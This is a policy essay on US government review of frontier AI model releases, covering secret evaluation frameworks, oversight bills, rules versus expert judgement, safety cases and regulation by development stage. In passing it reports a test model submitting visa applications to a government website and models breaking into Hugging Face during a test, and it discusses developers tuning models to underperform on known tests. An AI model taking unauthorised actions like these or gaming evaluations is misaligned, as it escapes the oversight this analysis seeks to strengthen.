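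A month later, people familiar with the process told Axios that it still had no clear definition of a covered model. One of them summarised the government's approach as telling companies, "you know what I mean". The NSA may have a precise classified threshold that these people had not seen, but a company deciding whether to approach the government would still have had little guidance.

The framework excludes open-weight models. Axios reports that it includes an explicit statement that it does not restrict them after release. A voluntary American process would be unlikely to attract Chinese developers in any case. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned that the exclusion would be harder to defend as open models caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in some tests. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that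 officials told companies in August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

By September the secrecy had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of left- and right-wing groups also asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the August preview. A large company that had seen the framework could plan a release around it, while a smaller rival might learn of a requirement only after finishing its model. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it also prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

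### Who else may test the models

Secrecy matters more if nobody else can check the government's work. In June officials told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the order into effect, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Gizmodo. CAISI still published its assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute in July, so the pause did not stop all its public reporting.

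The administration also asked American developers not to give the British institute their new models before release. It had dropped this request by October, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change restored a useful second opinion, since the institute publishes detailed results, as it did for Mythos Preview. A British test cannot reveal the NSA's threshold, but a large disagreement between the two governments about a model would be a reason to re-examine both tests.

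In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies had to report and fix security incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the task force called reporting a national security obligation but specified no penalty for failing to report.

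The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of AI models. Members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

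### Reasons to keep a test secret

A developer that knows what is on a test can train its model to do badly on it. Suppose the NSA's test had 100 hacking tasks and the threshold was 60. A developer whose model solved 65 could remove the training material most useful for six of them and avoid the review, with a model almost as dangerous as before. A developer can't make such precise adjustments for tasks it has never seen. Secrecy also helps when the developer is honest, because published tasks tend to end up in training data and make later scores misleading.

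Officials also have information that companies lack. They may know which flaws foreign hackers are exploiting, or which government systems would be slow to recover from an attack. A test based on this knowledge could measure danger better than public puzzles, but publishing it would help attackers. Intelligence might also justify delaying a model that looked safe to its developer, for example if officials knew that a hostile state had found a way past the model's safeguards.

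These are good reasons for hiding test questions and some of the evidence, but much weaker reasons for hiding what kinds of ability lead to a review, who decides, or how long it can take. Knowing that the review had to end within 30 days would not help a developer cheat on the test.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic discovered errors late in its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, and a government test could contain similar ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director helps set the standard and also decides whether a model meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. Their staff could handle classified material and would not depend on AI companies for money. The centres would still depend on the government, so they would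 be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

### Licensing in all but name

A developer that does not know the criteria for a decision cannot predict it and may be unable to challenge it. Anthropic could dispute the jailbreak in June only because it had found what it believed was the report behind the directive. If the government had relied on classified evidence, the company might not have known what to dispute.

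The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only, because developers have seen what happened to Anthropic. A company may legally refuse a request, but it knows that officials can then issue a compulsory directive. The centre, a progressive think tank that often criticises Trump, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

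The word "licensing" fits some of these events better than others. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence, and the executive order does not require one. But OpenAI waited for what Axios called a "green light" before releasing GPT-5.6 broadly. If developers routinely wait for approval because they fear the consequences of releasing without it, the result is much like licensing, except that a licensing law would normally set out the conditions and a way to appeal.

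Officials can also use undisclosed criteria for purposes other than safety. In the centre's hypothetical examples, they name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse its Democratic counterpart, or hold back a model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Transformer* found it hard to tell whether the June directive came from concern about safety or hostility to the company.

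The GPT-5.6 request is some evidence against hostility to Anthropic, since OpenAI had much better relations with the administration and still faced restrictions. The harsher treatment of Anthropic also has an innocent explanation, because Anthropic had declined to pause its release, while OpenAI agreed to limit its own. But political favouritism could produce the same pattern. Published criteria and written reasons would let a court or Congress compare them with what officials had done, though they would not prevent favouritism.

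### A public trigger with classified tests behind it

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes publishing the conditions for a review while keeping the detailed tests secret. She points to export controls, for which the government has long published limits on things such as encryption key length and computer hardware performance. A company can check its product against these limits without knowing how officials assess the danger.

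For AI, the public trigger for a review might be a training-compute threshold or a specified hacking ability. A developer would know before finishing a model whether to expect a review, and NSA specialists would then use their classified tests. De Mooy regards compute only as a first screen, because a developer can greatly improve a model after its main training with little extra computation. She wants officials to consider such changes and the developer's release plans, and to update the trigger as the technology develops.

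She would also add several protections for developers:

- Reviews would have a maximum length, and the developer could release the model when time ran out.
- To restrict it for longer, officials would have to name the law that allowed them to and explain their reasons in writing.
- The developer could appeal to a different authority.
- The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long it had taken and what it had decided.

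In June, rules like these would have required officials to give Anthropic a written reason that it could challenge, but Anthropic still would not have known in advance whether Fable 5 would pass. A public trigger lets a company predict that a review will happen, but the result still depends on a secret test and on the judgement of the people who interpret it.

If models were released automatically at the deadline, a dangerous one could be released before the NSA had finished testing it, while unlimited extensions would let the government block a model without ever deciding that it was dangerous. De Mooy's compromise would allow a longer restriction only under a specific legal power. This would work only if Congress had provided a suitable one.

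### Bills in Congress

Several proposals would create such a power. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). This duty would be a standard rather than a fixed rule.

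The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act relies more on fixed requirements. De Mooy says it includes a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and New York's, along with independent audits and security testing. Senator Maria Cantwell released principles in October that included a federal role in testing. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Center would also let Congress override the president's decision. That would provide a check on the president but could turn a technical dispute into a party-line vote.

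Bills were still in committee in December, when Microsoft also called for mandatory testing. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that two Democrats and a Republican were forming a House group on AI safety, and that Senator Elissa Slotkin wanted a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw nuclear technology from 1946. Members of such a committee could examine classified tests on the public's behalf. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Trump could still veto a bill that limited his discretion.

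## The case for fixed rules and the case for expert judgement

Most policies on releasing AI models, including the American bills, combine fixed requirements with official discretion, and people disagree about how much to rely on each. Those who favour judgement point out how little anyone can foresee about a general-purpose model, while those who favour rules distrust the people who do the judging.

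### Uses that nobody listed

The argument for judgement has three premises:

1. Nobody can list all the harmful uses of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. A fixed rule catches only the uses that its authors listed.
3. Some unlisted uses may be dangerous enough to justify restricting or withholding a model.

If these claims are true, somebody has to search each new model for dangers the rule missed, and somebody must be able to act on the findings.

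The first premise is hard to dispute. Lists of agents in dual-use biology missed dangerous experiments, and a general-purpose model has many more uses than a microbe. But it also applies to experts. They can examine the finished model and follow up surprises, whereas rule-writers often have to work before the model exists. Experts will probably find some of the dangers that the rule missed, but not all of them.

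The second premise is true only of rules about uses. Other rules require a procedure, such as 20 days of open-ended testing by outsiders, or set a numerical limit on how much harm is tolerable. These rules can cover unexpected dangers, but they still depend on judgement. Testers have to recognise a danger when they see it, and an estimate of total harm includes only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to model.

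Lawmakers can also revise a rule when a new danger appears, if they are quick enough. If developers release a new generation of models every four months and a legislature takes two years to change a law, six generations will come out under the old rule. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* therefore recommends keeping most technical details, such as thresholds and evaluation metrics, out of primary legislation and delegating them to competent authorities. An authority that could revise a rule in two months would rarely be more than one generation behind, but someone would still have to notice the danger first.

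The argument shows that an assessment needs an open-ended search by people who understand the model, but not that those people should also decide on the release. A rule could rely on testers' judgement and still bind the developer, for example by requiring it to hold back a model whenever two of three independent testers reported a serious new danger.

### Judges with something to gain

The argument for fixed rules starts from the people who make the decision:

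1. Those who judge whether a model is safe usually have money, rank or political advantage at stake.
2. Such interests can distort even an honest judgement, especially when the evidence is ambiguous.
3. Outsiders often cannot check the judgement, because the evidence is confidential or consists of the judges' own experience.

It follows that somebody should set the limits beforehand, when nobody knows which models they will stop.

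Choosing judges with no stake in the result would weaken the first premise, but there may not be enough of them. Schuett and colleagues observed in 2024 that much of the relevant expertise was in private industry. The third premise is weaker when a company lets outsiders examine its evidence, as Anthropic did with METR, though the public may still see only part of that evidence.

The main objection is that whoever writes a rule can rewrite or reinterpret it. Anthropic did both with its scaling policy. A rule set beforehand restrains a company only if somebody else controls its wording and application. This is a reason to prefer laws to voluntary policies, although companies can lobby lawmakers.

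Schuett and colleagues think that developers' incentives could justify either fixed rules or expert judgement. A company that would interpret "acceptable risk" too generously might also exploit the loopholes in a precise rule. They cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and comply with a clear limit only during those tests.

Keeping rules up to date also conflicts with making them binding. If officials can easily revise a limit, they can keep up with the technology, but a company that would benefit can more easily persuade them to weaken it. One solution would be to let officials tighten a limit at once but apply a looser one only to models whose training began after the change. Relaxing the limit would then not help a company release a model it had already finished. Officials would still have to decide which changes counted as looser, which is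 difficult when a new definition is stricter in one respect and more lenient in another.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards usually cost more to apply, because people have to settle the details in each case. A rule is therefore worth writing if enough similar cases come up:

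Cases needed = extra cost of writing the rule ÷ saving per case

Suppose a detailed rule for assessing models costs $20 million more to write than a standard. Each assessment costs $0.5 million under the rule and $1.5 million under the standard, so the rule pays for itself after 20 models. If five developers each release four models a year, that takes a year. But if new abilities make the rule obsolete after six months, it will have covered only ten models, and regulators and developers together will have spent $10 million more than under the standard.

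Model releases are frequent, but they are alike only in some respects. Developers of closed models always have to protect the weights, and all developers have to give testers enough time, so rules about security and testing can last for many releases. A minor update may also be similar enough to its predecessor that a short set of fixed tests is sufficient. But the first model with a new dangerous ability has no close precedent, so rules based on earlier models may be least useful for the most important decisions. The calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes. One dangerous release could do far more than $20 million in damage, and an unnecessary ban could deprive defenders of a valuable tool.

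Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily work out what it requires. Schuett and colleagues consider unclear requirements less of a problem for leading AI developers, because they are a few large companies that can handle some uncertainty. A start-up that publishes its weights may find it harder to work out what "acceptable risk" requires.

A fixed rule can be detailed. Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from whether lawmakers settle its content in advance. Lawmakers could set one limit for downloadable weights, another for public online services and a third for services restricted to vetted users. This would suit more cases than a single limit, but would take more work to write and need updating in more places.

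### From principles to rules, and back again

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and adding more specific rules as knowledge grows. They would have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers apply the principles while regulators build their own expertise. Schuett and colleagues argue that it is easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to prescribe better ones.

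Some requirements could be made specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues thought lawmakers could already specify what developers must report about their models, but wanted requirements for checking training data to remain general because researchers did not understand well enough which data caused which dangers.

US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction. It began with detailed rules, but these did not prevent the Three Mile Island accident and people considered them too burdensome. From the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators. The nuclear example also suggests that more knowledge does not always lead to more detailed rules, because a regulator that can estimate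 the risk from a particular plant has less need to prescribe every safety measure in it.

Starting with principles is risky if regulators learn slowly, because until they catch up, the companies that interpret "acceptable risk" most generously have the most freedom. Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if adequate safety measures already existed, if people outside the leading companies could improve those measures equally well, or if legal certainty were especially important.

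### What the research on experts shows

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a review by Grove and colleagues of 136 such studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

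Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. In one study, 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg made a formula for each clinician that imitated the weight the clinician gave to each part of the test. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no extra medical knowledge, but always produced the same result from the same evidence. A release committee could gain some of this consistency by having each member score every model separately on the same questions before any discussion.

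These results do not show that a fixed limit on releases would be better than expert judgement. Researchers could check the formulas against what happened to people, but there may be no record of harm against which to check a limit on hacking-test scores. Even in medicine, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that formulas for diagnosis were rarely better than doctors' judgement. There was usually a trade-off between missing fewer diagnoses and giving fewer false alarms.

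Although Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' mistakes and Klein had studied their successes, they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The setting must be regular enough to provide reliable clues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Some nurses caring for newborns could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them. Stock pickers have much less to learn from, because prices already reflect any useful public information. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, similarly describe a consensus that expertise develops only under particular conditions.

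People who assess AI models meet these conditions for some parts of their work. A red-teamer quickly learns whether a jailbreak worked, and a security specialist can test an exploit by running it. Neither gets much feedback on whether releasing a model will lead to a catastrophe. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise", and warn that experts' confidence is not a reliable sign that they are right. Virologists' poor forecasts of how novices would do in a laboratory may be an example.

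Formulas have demanding requirements too. Kahneman and Klein recommend using them for personal loans, and list five conditions that make a formula workable. Decisions about leading AI models meet few of them:

| What a formula needs | Personal loans | Releases of leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| An adequate list of factors | Facts about the borrower | Test scores, with a disputed link to harm |
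| A measurable outcome | Whether the borrower repaid | Harm that is often hard to trace to a model |
| Many similar cases | Large numbers of past loans | Few releases, often with new abilities |
| Benefits that justify the cost | Yes | Probably, because the stakes are high |
| Conditions that change slowly | Usually | Models and attackers that change within months |

Rare catastrophes leave both experts and formulas with little evidence. Suppose one assessor thinks each release has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a catastrophe, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 2,000. The chance that 20 releases will pass without a catastrophe is 90 per cent by the first estimate and 99 per cent by the second. Somebody who at first found the two estimates equally plausible should therefore be only about 52 per cent confident in the lower one after 20 uneventful releases. A formula would have the same problem,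 because the records would contain no catastrophes that could be used to identify warning signs.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients. Feedback on release decisions can mislead in a different way, because a developer's experts may take an uneventful year as proof that they were right, whether they released the model or withheld it.

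### Combining rules with judgement

A fixed trigger for an expert review can be cautious, because a false alarm leads to a review rather than a ban. Advocates of rules often leave room for judgement at the next step. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a "rules-based approach", with a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing the use of a model. One of its grounds for doing so is a "substantial" risk to public safety, so officials would have to judge how much risk is substantial.

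A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Schuett and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is sufficiently safe. For example, a developer might claim that it can safely offer a model with strong hacking abilities to vetted companies. It might argue that criminals cannot pass the vetting, that monitors will catch customers who misuse the model, and that nobody can steal the weights. Reviewers would then look for the weakest claim. If the argument needed all three claims to be true, and reviewers gave each an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about 86 per cent.

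If the evidence is inconclusive, the developer has to gather more or change its plans. This requirement is useful when a test cannot determine whether a model is dangerous. But the developer's safety argument may leave out dangers that nobody considered, and the developer will naturally present its own model favourably. Reviewers therefore need enough time and expertise to challenge the argument.

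Schuett and colleagues suggest that some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, where they could see problems while a model was still in development instead of relying on a report the company prepared for its launch. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* examines the broader practice of supervision, which gives officials access to information and considerable discretion, sometimes with little accountability. It recommends supervision only where no other form of regulation would work, the goal is important enough to justify the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve that goal. Officials who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share the staff's outlook. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating officials between companies and having colleagues elsewhere check their decisions.

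Early warning of a dangerous ability can help people prepare for it, whether or not a particular model is released. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes a US government coordinator to collect reports of such abilities from developers and others who find them. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", such as government agencies that could take countermeasures. For instance, if a developer found that its model could exploit a common type of industrial controller, the coordinator could warn the agency that protects power stations.

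IAPS wants Congress to strengthen reporting requirements and developers to give independent researchers a clear way to report their findings. It also recommends a common language for describing dangerous abilities and deciding which reports are urgent. Without one, the coordinator might receive hundreds of reports and not know which to handle first. Warnings are also of limited use to defenders who lack the staff to act on them, as many open-source maintainers found during Project Glasswing.

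### Forecasts that can turn out wrong

Klein developed the premortem to help teams find weaknesses in their own plans. The team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster. Each member has two minutes to write down reasons for the failure, and then everyone shares theirs, starting with the leader. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain. Kahneman and Klein add that the exercise brings out doubts that an organisation may suppress once it has committed to a plan. A developer could hold a premortem shortly before a release, when staff may be most reluctant to object.

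In October 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, applied the idea to terrorism. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, makes nine predictions about how the first major attack may happen, and describes two hypothetical scenarios. Unlike OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, the predictions are falsifiable. But they are hard to check until there is a major attack, and a single attack would provide little evidence of the forecasters' skill.

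Developers could get feedback sooner by forecasting smaller events. Before each release, assessors might estimate the chance that somebody will publish a universal jailbreak for the model within 90 days. If they put it at 10 per cent for each of 20 models, they should expect it to happen to about two. If it happened to eight, the developer would have good reason to think its assessors were too optimistic about the safeguards. These forecasts would give assessors some of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, although success at them would not prove that assessors could predict a catastrophe.

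### Whether release is the right moment to decide

A decision about release may come too late. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A developer might also use a powerful model to speed up its own research without offering the model to customers. A rule that applied only to releases would not cover these cases.

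The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends focusing regulation on the large developers at the frontier rather than on particular models or uses. Its main reason is that governments and the public need to understand the risks of advanced AI development better. Regulation of this kind could also cover what a company does before a release. Different risks begin at different stages:

| Stage | New risk | What the developer can still do |
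|---|---|---|
| Training | Somebody steals the model | Stop training and delete its copies |
| Use by staff | The model damages systems inside or outside the company | Disconnect the model |
| Online release | Customers misuse the model | Add safeguards or withdraw access |
| Publication of weights | Anyone can alter and misuse the model | Warn people, but not recall the copies |

A regulator could set a fixed requirement for each stage, such as a security inspection before training or a review before staff connect the model to important systems. Reviewers would have less evidence at the earlier stages, as Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview showed. A developer could therefore start by giving a few employees access on isolated computers, and let more people use the model only after reviewers had examined how it behaved. A review before release would still be necessary, because customers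 will try things that the company's own staff did not.
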